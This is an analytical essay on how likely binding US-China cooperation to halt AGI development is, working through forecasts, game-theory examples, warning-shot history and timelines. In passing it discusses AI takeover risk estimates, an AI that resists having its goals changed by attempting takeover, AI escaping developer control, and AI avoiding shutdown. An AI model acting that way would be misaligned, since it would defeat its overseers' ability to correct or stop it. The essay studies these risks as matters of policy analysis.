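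The bias works in the opposite direction when people multiply the chances that safeguards fail. Four layers of protection that each work half the time leave a 6.25% chance of destruction. Adding two more with the same reliability lowers it to 1.6%, so an optimist can make the estimated danger very small by thinking of more layers. Yudkowsky warns against this too, saying that his ability to write fifteen stories about how things could turn out okay is no reason to think that they will. The same arithmetic can therefore make either cooperation or disaster look unlikely, depending on which one someone chooses to break into parts.

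The reply is that multiplying can be valid, because some plans do need many things to go right. If a plan depends on eight independent conditions and each has a 90% chance, the plan has only a 43% chance, and someone who guessed the total directly might easily miss this. Someone who says "20%" without listing any steps has still made assumptions about them, but nobody else can see what those assumptions were.

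This is a good defence of breaking a question into parts, but it doesn't justify every estimate made that way. A low estimate deserves little weight if it comes from a long list of steps with middling probabilities, ignores how success at one step affects the next, and leaves out other routes to cooperation. It deserves more weight if its author has dealt with these problems and can explain why the answer differs from a direct guess.

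### The odds that the planners give their own plan

The most direct published estimate of extreme cooperation comes from the people who recommend it in *AI 2040*. They give a 5–20% probability to Plan A, the scenario's deal between the United States and China, "or something like it", according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Daniel Kokotajlo's July interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

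The Japanese firm Timewell reports a different figure from the same authors in an explainer, giving Plan A a 3–15% chance. It says they consider Plan D, a race at full speed, the most likely course, at 25–50%. The gap between the Plan A figures may exist because "something like it" covers more than the plan itself. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to a Lawfare podcast. On either figure, the authors expect their recommendation to fail, so they are unlikely to be exaggerating its chances to win support.

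The scenario is not evidence for either figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write it, it assumes that America makes only good decisions while every other country behaves realistically. Its writers therefore worked hardest on whether China would agree. They think China plausibly would, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the trailing state is harder to persuade, because a joint pause leaves the leader ahead. Plan A avoids this problem by letting other countries catch up, but that requires a larger sacrifice from the United States.

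Cooperation also depends on whether the United States would make such an offer. If China had a 50% chance of accepting a serious offer, an overall 5–20% chance of cooperation would imply a 10–40% chance that the United States would make one and stick to it. The 50% is invented, but the calculation shows that a sceptic and an optimist might really be disagreeing about what the United States would do.

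The agreement also has to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. An AI agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and one with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would have a 35% chance. If the chance of signing were 20%, the chance of ten years' restraint would then be only 12% or 7%, respectively. A probability quoted for Plan A is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it covers only signing the agreement or also keeping it for a given period.

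Even a lasting agreement might not prevent catastrophe. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if Plan A happens. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with a decade of work, but he doesn't expect people to get that long, so he doesn't expect them to solve it in time.

### Plans sorted by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers different levels of political will. For each level, he asks what people could do about misaligned AI and how likely AI would then be to take over.

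| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little | Between A and E |
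| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

Only Plan A is extreme cooperation. *AI 2040* uses the same letters with slightly different meanings. Its Plan B, for example, involves sabotaging China's AI projects.

The 7% is the probability of disaster given cooperation, not the probability of cooperation. It is lower than Kokotajlo's 15%, but the two don't necessarily conflict, since a total catastrophe might have causes other than an AI takeover. The two estimates are also not independent, because Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*.

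On these numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk of takeover by about 0.7 points. That may overstate the effect of cooperation itself. Governments would be most likely to find the will for Plan A after clear evidence of danger, which would make companies more careful even without an agreement. Part of the difference between 7% and 75% could therefore come from the evidence.

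Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This suggests that he doesn't think Plan A can be relied on, but his advice is about where work would do the most good. Someone who thought Plan A fairly likely could still follow this advice if they could do little themselves to bring Plan A about.

The February 2026 survey, which 59 people answered, provides similarly indirect evidence. The organisers asked about the risk of extinction, the date of AGI and where the field should spend its resources, but not how likely cooperation was. The areas respondents most wanted to strengthen included relations between China and the United States, advocacy and policy. This shows they thought cooperation was important and neglected, but they could also have thought it unlikely. The organisers had also invited people who already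 took the danger seriously.

### Which event is the number about?

None of these estimates can be checked soon. Forecasting platforms and expert panels can score forecasts only on questions with a deadline and a clear test, such as whether the United States and China will have signed a written limit on AI training by the end of 2028. Looser questions are easier to satisfy because, for example, the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November might count as "an agreement on AI", even though it doesn't limit training runs.

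A forecast of a weaker form of cooperation can still be useful because it puts an upper bound on the probability of stronger forms. If a binding limit has a 15% chance by some date, one that also covers every frontier developer and includes inspections has at most a 15% chance by the same date. The forecast doesn't show how far below that bound the probability is.

The table shows what each published figure measures. Only the figures for Plan A are direct estimates of the chance of extreme cooperation. They date from summer 2026, before Amodei's essay, the White House Accord and Trump's promise of joint guardrails.

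| Source | Event | Assuming that | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* | Worldwide coordination to prevent AGI is the reason | The outcome is okay | 7% |
| The same market | A tremendous effort to delay AI is the reason | The outcome is okay | 5% |
| The same market | Better coordination through early AI is the reason | The outcome is okay | 5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | A ban protects humanity for thousands of years | No technical barrier does so | 10–90%, for illustration |
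| Assadi | States coordinate well enough to hold back competition | There is no world government | None given |
| Rodriguez and Cox | Plan A or something like it happens | Nothing further | 5–20% |
| Timewell | Plan A happens | Nothing further | 3–15% |
| Rodriguez and Cox | Total catastrophe | Plan A happens | About 15% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | There is the political will for Plan A | 7% |

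## How cooperation and the arrival of general AI affect each other's probability

The chance of extreme cooperation depends partly on when AGI arrives, and that date depends partly on whether rivals cooperate, since a halt would postpone AGI. As AGI gets closer, fear may make governments more willing to agree to a halt, or the hope of winning may make them less willing. The table lists the main effects and the kind of evidence for each.

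| Cause | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cooperate | AGI comes later | Company pauses of a few weeks, but no case involving states |
| AGI looks near, so people are alarmed | Cooperation more likely | Opinion polls and changes of mind inside AI companies |
| AGI looks near, so winning is worth more | Cooperation less likely | Official statements and new chip controls |
| An AI accident frightens people | Either | Mixed history, conflicting arguments |
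| AGI comes soon | Less time to negotiate | The time that past treaties took |
| Algorithms improve and chips spread | Later agreements are harder to check | A measured trend in algorithms, otherwise argument |
| AI helps people to bargain and to check | Cooperation more likely | Mostly argument |
| AI damages trust | Cooperation less likely | Mostly argument |

The first effect is the least controversial, because a halt is meant to delay AGI. The length of the delay is much less certain. The pauses of summer 2026 held up particular models for weeks, but no government has yet held back AI development, so nobody has observed how much time a treaty would gain. A weak agreement might delay AGI but make it more dangerous. If it stopped only the best-known companies, the first AGI could come from a secret project that nobody was checking.

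### Fear and the hope of winning

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

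However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. More wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone, but are compatible if an agreement slows China too. An American president could therefore find support for a pacing agreement with China more easily than for a halt.

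Neither poll shows that people became worried because AGI was getting closer. Many are mainly afraid for their jobs, and a single poll cannot show a change over time. Better evidence comes from people who work on the most advanced models. Amodei called for a slowdown after he saw AI speeding up its own development, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for the tools to slow down. But a government may react differently to the same news.

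The American government has reacted in both ways. In September Trump agreed to an incident channel with China but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination against the risks of AI (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI that same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and the next day he promised joint guardrails. Cooperation and rivalry seem to be growing together, though trade disputes and domestic politics also affect both.

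Whether fear or ambition has the greater effect depends on which grows faster as AGI approaches. In the earlier example of two developers, each had to be 93% confident that the other would slow down. If the value of winning and the harm from a catastrophe both doubled, every payoff would double and the required confidence would still be 93%. Cooperation becomes easier in that example only if the developers' fear of a catastrophe grows by a larger proportion than the prize.

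### Would a warning shot bring cooperation?

People who expect cooperation to come late often expect a warning shot to cause it, and many of them have the Chernobyl disaster in mind. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions. These required states to report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries and arranged for help afterwards, but they didn't require any state to give up a reactor. The closest equivalent for AI is the incident channel that the United States and China have promised, which would be a much smaller step than a halt.

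Conditions after Chernobyl were also unusually favourable for a treaty. The fallout crossed borders and clearly came from one reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had both Cold War blocs as members and knew how to draft treaties. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did no harm abroad and led to no treaty. Covid-19 killed millions, but governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has weak enforcement and does not include the United States. AI has no comparable agency, and an accident might be hard to trace to a particular model.

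Theory also gives reason to doubt that fear alone would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between a leader and a follower in which a disaster hurts both, whoever causes it. A warning shot may convince them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. But this makes both winning and losing the race worse, so the advantage of winning may not change.

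To illustrate this with made-up numbers, suppose that winning safely is worth 50, losing safely is worth nothing, and whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both sides hold back, they share the prize of 50 equally and the risk falls to 5%. The table shows each side's expected payoff before and after a warning shot doubles the loss they assign to a disaster.

| Outcome for one side | A disaster costs 100 | A disaster costs 200 |
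|---|---|---|
| It wins the race | 20 | 0 |
| It loses the race | −20 | −40 |
| Both hold back | 18.75 | 13.75 |

Winning is better than losing by 40 in both columns, so the warning shot does not reduce the pressure to win. It could even increase it. If each side thought its rival had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and that its own chance was only 20%, the advantage of winning would grow from 50 to 60. Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals could respond to a frightening accident by racing harder.

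But the last row changes the conclusion, because winning was slightly better than holding back together before the warning shot and is much worse afterwards. The warning shot makes an agreement more attractive without making it safer to hold back alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly allows a warning shot to work if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for damage or requiring them to share very large profits. A warning shot is therefore likely to be most useful when somebody has a workable agreement ready.

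*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the accident would also have to come in time, happen suddenly, make a strong impression and surprise people. The public would have to blame AI and turn against its further development. The essay applies these tests to five possible warning shots and finds serious weaknesses in all of them.

| Possible warning shot | Why it might not lead to restraint |
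|---|---|
| A pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help | Investigators might never trace it to AI, and people would want AI to help fight it |
| AI in military command | Much of it is secret, it arrives gradually, and it makes armies want to lead |
| Armed robots | People get used to them, and they spare soldiers' lives |
| Much better software for drones | Governments may see a military opportunity |
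| A cyberattack on vital services | People would demand AI for defence, or blame the country that attacked |

For instance, the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 led to panic buying of petrol and White House involvement, yet the response focused on the attackers and on better security. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. It was written to persuade people not to wait for one, and it leaves job losses and rogue AI systems for later work. Omitting rogue systems matters because an AI that escaped its developer's control would be the clearest demonstration of the danger a halt is meant to prevent.

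Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are just as doubtful that a large shock would bring the world to its senses. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this idea "a fantasy". They think people might respond as they did to Covid-19, with measures that were half-hearted or made matters worse.

The forum post *Warning shots* argues that cooperation doesn't need a disaster. It says that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and that AI threatens politicians' own lives in a way that most accidents do not, so leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war. The post's best example is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. This example supports the claim that governments can take a danger seriously before a disaster, but not the claim that they will then cooperate.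 The Baruch Plan failed despite fear of the bomb, because leaders can fear for their own lives and still not trust each other.

The attack on Hugging Face, the nearest thing to a test so far, led to short pauses and helped change Amodei's mind, but no government accepted a binding limit. A more destructive incident might achieve more, but it may not happen before AGI arrives. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives two reasons to expect one: AI systems are very capable at some tasks and weak at others, so they may overestimate themselves, and a system that expects its developers to change its goals may attempt a clumsy takeover before it is ready. Both are plausible, but neither indicates how much time people would have after the incident.

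### Time to negotiate

If AGI arrives in 2028, governments have about two years to conclude an agreement. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole, when the parties had far less at stake, and arms control treaties have often taken longer. Governments can act faster in an emergency, as they did after Chernobyl, but in that case they worked through an existing institution and asked little of one another.

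A short time until AGI also limits who can negotiate. The next American president takes office in January 2029, so an agreement before then depends on Trump's views. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, his views are much less likely to be decisive, because several American presidents and probably more than one Chinese leader will have had a chance to negotiate.

How soon general AI arrives also affects how the two countries should proceed. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to agree on than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. This is sensible advice if the countries have ten years, but if they have only two, they could spend most of that time on farm trade.

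The time between leaders becoming alarmed and AGI arriving matters most. If they become alarmed only a year before AGI, they have a year to reach an agreement, whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. A later date helps mainly because it gives people more years to test verification methods, build institutions and let officials get to know one another.

### Agreements get harder to check

Waiting also has a drawback. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a dangerous training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need only about 120 in four years.

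Scher and colleagues also expect more chips to spread around the world and the supply chain to become less concentrated. They think large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their security. Inspectors would have less to uncover if governments reached an agreement before building them. Once AI could do most AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models.

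Some verification methods are not ready yet, so a delay could make an agreement easier to check if governments used the time to develop them. If they waited without preparing, chips and algorithms would keep improving while the means of checking them did not. The argument for starting early is therefore stronger than the argument that an agreement must be complete within a year or two.

### AI as negotiator and as a source of mistrust

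AI might make cooperation easier. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) identifies four abilities that help people cooperate: understanding what others want and can do, communicating with them, making commitments that others believe, and building institutions. Negotiators in talks about AI could use AI systems to look for terms that both countries prefer to a race. Inspectors could use them to search millions of records of chip use for suspicious patterns, and software in the chips could make some promises difficult to break.

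These are possibilities rather than results. Dafoe and colleagues propose a research programme and illustrate it with self-driving cars and pandemic preparation. Governments in an arms race often have reason to hide their capabilities, unlike a self-driving car changing lanes. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that people can use cooperative abilities to exclude or coerce others. For example, a device that makes promises believable can do the same for threats.

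Understanding a rival better makes cooperation more likely only if what one learns is reassuring. If one government in a stag hunt used AI to discover that the other planned to cheat, cooperation would end sooner. This discovery would help the honest government, but it would not increase the chance of an agreement.

AI could also make it harder for people to agree on what has happened. A different essay called *Warning shots*, about the loss of trust in experts, argues that a warning that might once have united a country can now be dismissed or drowned out before people take it in. It adds that AI now improves so steadily that few single events stand out. Governments could have the same problem with each other. A state that received convincing video of a secret data centre might suspect that the video was made with AI, and a state that was cheating could claim that real evidence was fake.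 These fears are reasonable, but they don't show how often such doubts would prevent an agreement.

AI's help with coordination may also come too late. A system capable enough to design and monitor a difficult treaty may appear only shortly before a dangerous AI system does. If the gap is a year or two, governments would have to trust the new system with their security almost immediately, whereas ten years would let them test it on smaller disputes first. Whether AI can help governments coordinate in time therefore depends partly on how slowly it develops.

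### An example with invented probabilities

Some of these effects make cooperation and AGI more likely to occur together, and others make that less likely. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2032 if nobody halted development. Call the worlds where it would "near" worlds and the others "far" worlds. A halt has a 15% chance of happening in a near world, where people are more alarmed, and a 5% chance in a far world. In a near world with a halt, AGI still has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, perhaps because somebody cheats. In a far world, it never arrives by then.

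The probability of a halt is 60% × 15% plus 40% × 5%, or 11%. AGI arrives in the 51% of worlds that are near and have no halt, and in a tenth of the 9% that are near and have a halt, for a total of 51% + 0.9% = 51.9%.

| | Halt | No halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2032 | 0.9% | 51% | 51.9% |
| No AGI by then | 10.1% | 38% | 48.1% |
| Total | 11% | 89% | 100% |

If AGI has arrived by 2033, the probability that there was a halt is 1.7% (0.9% / 51.9%). If AGI hasn't arrived, the probability is 21% (10.1% / 48.1%). Being near AGI triples the chance of a halt, but a halt then usually prevents AGI from arriving, so halts and the arrival of AGI are negatively correlated.

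The probability of cooperation given AGI therefore depends on what "given AGI" means. It is 15% given that AGI is near, and 1.7% given that AGI has arrived. Two people who each quoted one of these figures could seem to disagree by a factor of nine even if they agreed about everything.

### Observing a halt and causing one

The chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is 8.2% (0.9% / 11%) in worlds with a halt and 57.3% (51% / 89%) in worlds without one, a difference of about 49 percentage points. This may differ from the effect of bringing about a halt, which is what someone deciding whether to work for one needs to know.

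That difference understates the effect of a halt, because most halts in the example happen where AGI is near, just as most people who take a strong medicine are already ill. Measuring the effect requires comparing a halt in every world, whether AGI is near or far, with no halt in any world. AGI would arrive in 60% × 10%, or 6%, of worlds with the halt and in 60% without it, so the halt lowers the probability of AGI by 54 percentage points.

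The calculation assumes that a halt brought about by campaigners would work as well as one governments chose out of fear, but a government that signed under pressure might enforce the agreement badly or leave it sooner. If AGI arrived despite 30% rather than 10% of imposed halts in near worlds, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 would be 18%, and the effect of a halt would fall to 42 points.

A campaign also rarely causes a halt directly. It is more likely to make one somewhat more probable, and the benefit depends on whether it does so in near or far worlds. Raising the chance of a halt by ten percentage points in near worlds would reduce the overall chance of AGI by 2032 by 5.4 points. The same increase in far worlds would not reduce that chance, though it might prevent AGI from arriving after 2032.

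### Why separate forecasts should not be multiplied

Multiplying a forecast for cooperation by a forecast for AGI gives the wrong chance of both happening, because the two events are not independent. In the example, the chance that a halt happens and AGI arrives anyway is 0.9%, but multiplying the 11% chance of a halt by the 51.9% chance of AGI gives 5.7%. The chance of a halt followed by no AGI is 10.1%, but multiplying 11% by the 48.1% chance of no AGI gives 5.3%. Multiplication therefore makes failed halts look about six times as likely as they are, and successful ones about half as likely.

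It is also easy to count a halt twice. A forecaster who gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 may already have allowed for a halt. If so, reducing that figure by another 11% to allow for halts gives about 46%, which is too low. A forecast that assumes no halt does need the adjustment, but its size depends on how often halts happen in near worlds and how often they work.

Published forecasts include both kinds. The 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds by 2047 asked them to assume that scientific work continued without major disruption, so their answers are closer in kind to the example's 60% than to its 51.9%. A forecast on the website Metaculus is about what will actually happen, so it should include the effect of a possible halt. Anyone who compared the two without noticing this difference would misunderstand why the forecasts disagree.

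### Short and long timelines

Current forecasts of AI progress differ enough to matter. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. This implies slightly more than a 50% chance by the end of 2032, close to the example's overall 51.9%. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

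The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. These forecasts define AGI as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The later forecasts therefore deserve some caution, but the earlier ones don't directly contradict them because they define AGI differently.

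The table changes only one of the example's assumptions, the chance that AGI is near. The 20% and 90% are invented figures for someone with long timelines and someone with very short ones.

| Chance of AGI by 2032 without a halt | Chance of a halt | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Halt, given AGI | Halt, given no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 17% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 60% | 11% | 52% | 1.7% | 21% |
| 90% | 14% | 78% | 1.7% | 57% |

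The chance of a halt rises with shorter timelines because the example assumes that people become alarmed when AGI is near. The last column rises much more, because if AGI was almost certain to come by 2032 and did not, a halt is the most likely explanation. The fourth column does not change, because AGI arrives by 2032 only in near worlds, and the number of near worlds does not affect the share of those arrivals that follow a halt.

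However, someone with very short timelines might reasonably reject the 15%, because if governments had only two years, more alarm might not make up for the lack of time. With a 90% chance that AGI is near, the overall chance of a halt would fall below the original 11% if the chance in near worlds were less than about 12%. If the chance in near worlds were 6%, for example, the overall chance would be 5.9%. Shorter timelines can therefore make a halt more or less likely, depending on whether alarm or the lack of time has the larger effect, and the evidence is not enough to tell which.

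"By 2032" and "before AGI" are also different deadlines. Suppose AGI is two years away and the chance that a halt begins is 6% a year. The chance of a halt before AGI is then about 12%. Now suppose AGI is 25 years away and the chance is only 1.5% a year, because few people are alarmed. The chance of a halt in the next six years is about 9%, but the chance of one before AGI is about 31%. A person with longer timelines could therefore think a halt is less likely by 2032 but more likely before AGI.

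That optimism depends on inspectors still being able to check compliance when an agreement finally comes. Their task would be easier than today's trend suggests, because long timelines probably mean that algorithmic progress has slowed. If the computation needed for a dangerous model kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of more than three billion in twenty years, and counting chips would be useless. But AGI would be unlikely to take 25 years if algorithms improved that fast.

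## Why the estimates are fragile and how to decide without a firm number

Someone who gives extreme cooperation a 10% chance might mean that rivals will sign an agreement, that they will keep it, or that it will be strict and lasting enough to prevent a catastrophe. The figure also depends on who makes the estimate, which past cases the forecaster compares with AI, and how governments react to the forecast.

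### Signed, kept or sufficient

Forecasting websites show how much the wording of a question can matter.

| Event | Deadline | When people gave the forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | January 2025 | 35% |
| The US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | July 2025 | 19% |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% |
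| An enforced international moratorium on frontier AGI | Before 2034 | Undated | 23% |

The highest figure comes from 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, as would one that a country signed but never ratified, as the United States did with the 1996 nuclear test ban. Ratification may explain why the figure is so much lower in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). The 5% comes from another Metaculus question. Its stricter wording probably explains much of the drop from 35%, but forecasters may also have become more pessimistic in the seventeen months between the two questions.

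The 23% comes from a handful of traders on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. Although a moratorium needs serious enforcement, its estimate may be higher than the 5% because it has four more years to happen and the market's rules are broader than its title suggests. The rules allow a threshold based on speed and accept a coordinated policy in place of a formal agreement, so a strict pacing deal might count. A different Manifold market required an AI treaty to be legally binding and have at least three signatories, so a binding halt agreed by the United States and China alone would not have counted.

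A sufficient treaty is even harder to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty meant to last until AI development can go ahead safely, and nobody knows how long that would take. Suppose two people accept the earlier illustrative figures for a halt, a 20% chance of being signed and a 5% chance of collapsing each year. One thinks alignment needs two more years of work and the other thirty. Once signed, the halt has a 90% chance of lasting two years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The first person therefore gives a sufficient treaty an 18% chance and the second about 4%, even though they agree on how likely the halt is to be signed and to collapse.

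*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to settle questions about vaguely defined events by judgement. This would let people forecast such events, but they would also be forecasting the council's opinion. If a treaty proved badly insufficient, there might be no council left to record it.

It can be hard to settle even whether a simple event happened as promised. In *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the American text promised the next AI dialogue "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November, so a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording.

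### Which past cases count

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. No rule determines which cases are similar, and for AI agreements the base rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. The table uses the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, then adds the limits the superpowers accepted in 1963, 1972 and 1987.

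| Cases | What counts as success | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | The essential parties signed | 3 | 75% |
| The first four | They signed and largely complied | 2 | 50% |
| The first four | The leading rivals both gave up a large advantage and complied | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | The same, if all three superpower limits qualify | 3 | 43% |
| All seven | The same, if only the 1987 treaty qualifies, because it destroyed existing missiles | 1 | 14% |

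The third row describes extreme cooperation best, but four failures do not make the probability zero. A common correction, due to Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one in six, or 17%. Another standard correction adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 10%. With so few cases, the estimate depends about as much on the choice of correction as on the history.

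Counting years instead of treaties has the same problem. The superpowers accepted new limits in three of the 80 years since 1946, which suggests a 17% chance of new limits in any five-year period. If only the 45 years of the Cold War are relevant, the same three dates suggest 29%. Including the later START treaties would raise the first figure most. All these estimates are probably too high, because people remember signed treaties but forget most of the proposals that never reached negotiations.

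A similar dispute affects estimates of AI risk itself. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe sceptics who started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and opponents who started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One participant concluded that when reference classes conflict, nobody should start from an extremely confident position. That seems right for cooperation too. The historical record is not enough to distinguish a 10% chance of extreme cooperation from a 40% chance, but it gives little support for starting from 0.1% or 99%.

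### Forecasts that change behaviour

In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. In the earlier example of two developers, each needed 93% confidence. If both sides believe a forecast that cooperation is unlikely, that belief can cause cooperation to fail.

Suppose each of two governments has a 10% chance of being the type that always holds back and a 10% chance of being the type that always races. Otherwise, it holds back only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will too. If everyone believes that each government has a 10% chance of holding back, only the type that always holds back does so, and the belief is correct. If everyone believes the chance is 90%, all but the type that always races hold back, and that belief is correct too. If the governments' types are independent, the chance that both hold back is 1% in the first case and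 81% in the second. A forecaster who knew everything about the two governments except what they expected of each other could not tell which figure was right.

The effect disappears in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races whatever it expects the other to do. A president is also unlikely to base his view of China on 29 forecasters on a website. A low forecast probably does more harm by discouraging preparation. Officials who think a treaty is hopeless don't fund research on verification, so no workable treaty is ready when an accident frightens their leaders. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who described a related effect, where coordination becomes harder if people widely expect AGI to be very valuable, because access to the best models then looks like a strategic advantage.

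This might tempt advocates to exaggerate. In the example, a false forecast of 75% would work if both governments believed it, since each would then hold back 90% of the time. But a government that trusted the forecast and met a rival set on racing would be badly hurt, and nobody would believe the next forecast. Inspections and shared information give governments a reason to be more confident.

Forecasts of catastrophe can help prevent what they predict. If a high estimate of the danger frightens governments into an agreement that works, the estimate will look foolish, though the forecaster may have been right about what would have happened without the agreement.

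### What eight weeks of argument changed

If experts disagreed only because they had not listened to each other, a long discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about it, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew AI well.

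Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, and each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their minds about the long-term risk. Participants and organisers proposed about 250.

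At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap had narrowed by about a fifth, but argument explains little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination to slow or stop AI research seemed more likely than before.

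The study measured the risk of catastrophe rather than the chance of cooperation. But one of the groups' main disagreements was over how well society would respond to the danger, so each person's risk estimate already included an unstated forecast of something like cooperation.

Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Their main disagreement was not about the next few years either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but knowing the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance to at least one of several very bad outcomes from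 AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

The wording of the question affected this estimate too. The organisers defined a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. When they asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's answer was 1%, about eight times as high as for the original question.

This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. A later working paper, *Why They Disagree*, examined debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and traced the differences largely to beliefs about what causes what, which no single fact is likely to settle.

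Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior probabilities, and who know each other's conclusions and rationality, cannot disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people may not share priors. If disagreement about AI comes from different priors, discussing the same evidence further won't remove it.

Averaging doesn't provide a neutral answer either. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, but forecasters often average odds geometrically instead, which gives 1.7%. It is also unclear which group is better at forecasting cooperation and so deserves more weight. In an earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer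 on the technology. But superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions that were open for an average of 214 days. They may well be better at forecasting whether two governments will sign an agreement next year, though nobody has a comparable record on treaties twenty years away.

### One number, a range or none

Some people conclude that nobody should give numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of an AI catastrophe, and collects estimates that run up to 99.99%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess, though he has himself estimated 10–20%. A number can also look better supported than it is, because readers remember "10%" and forget the assumptions behind it.

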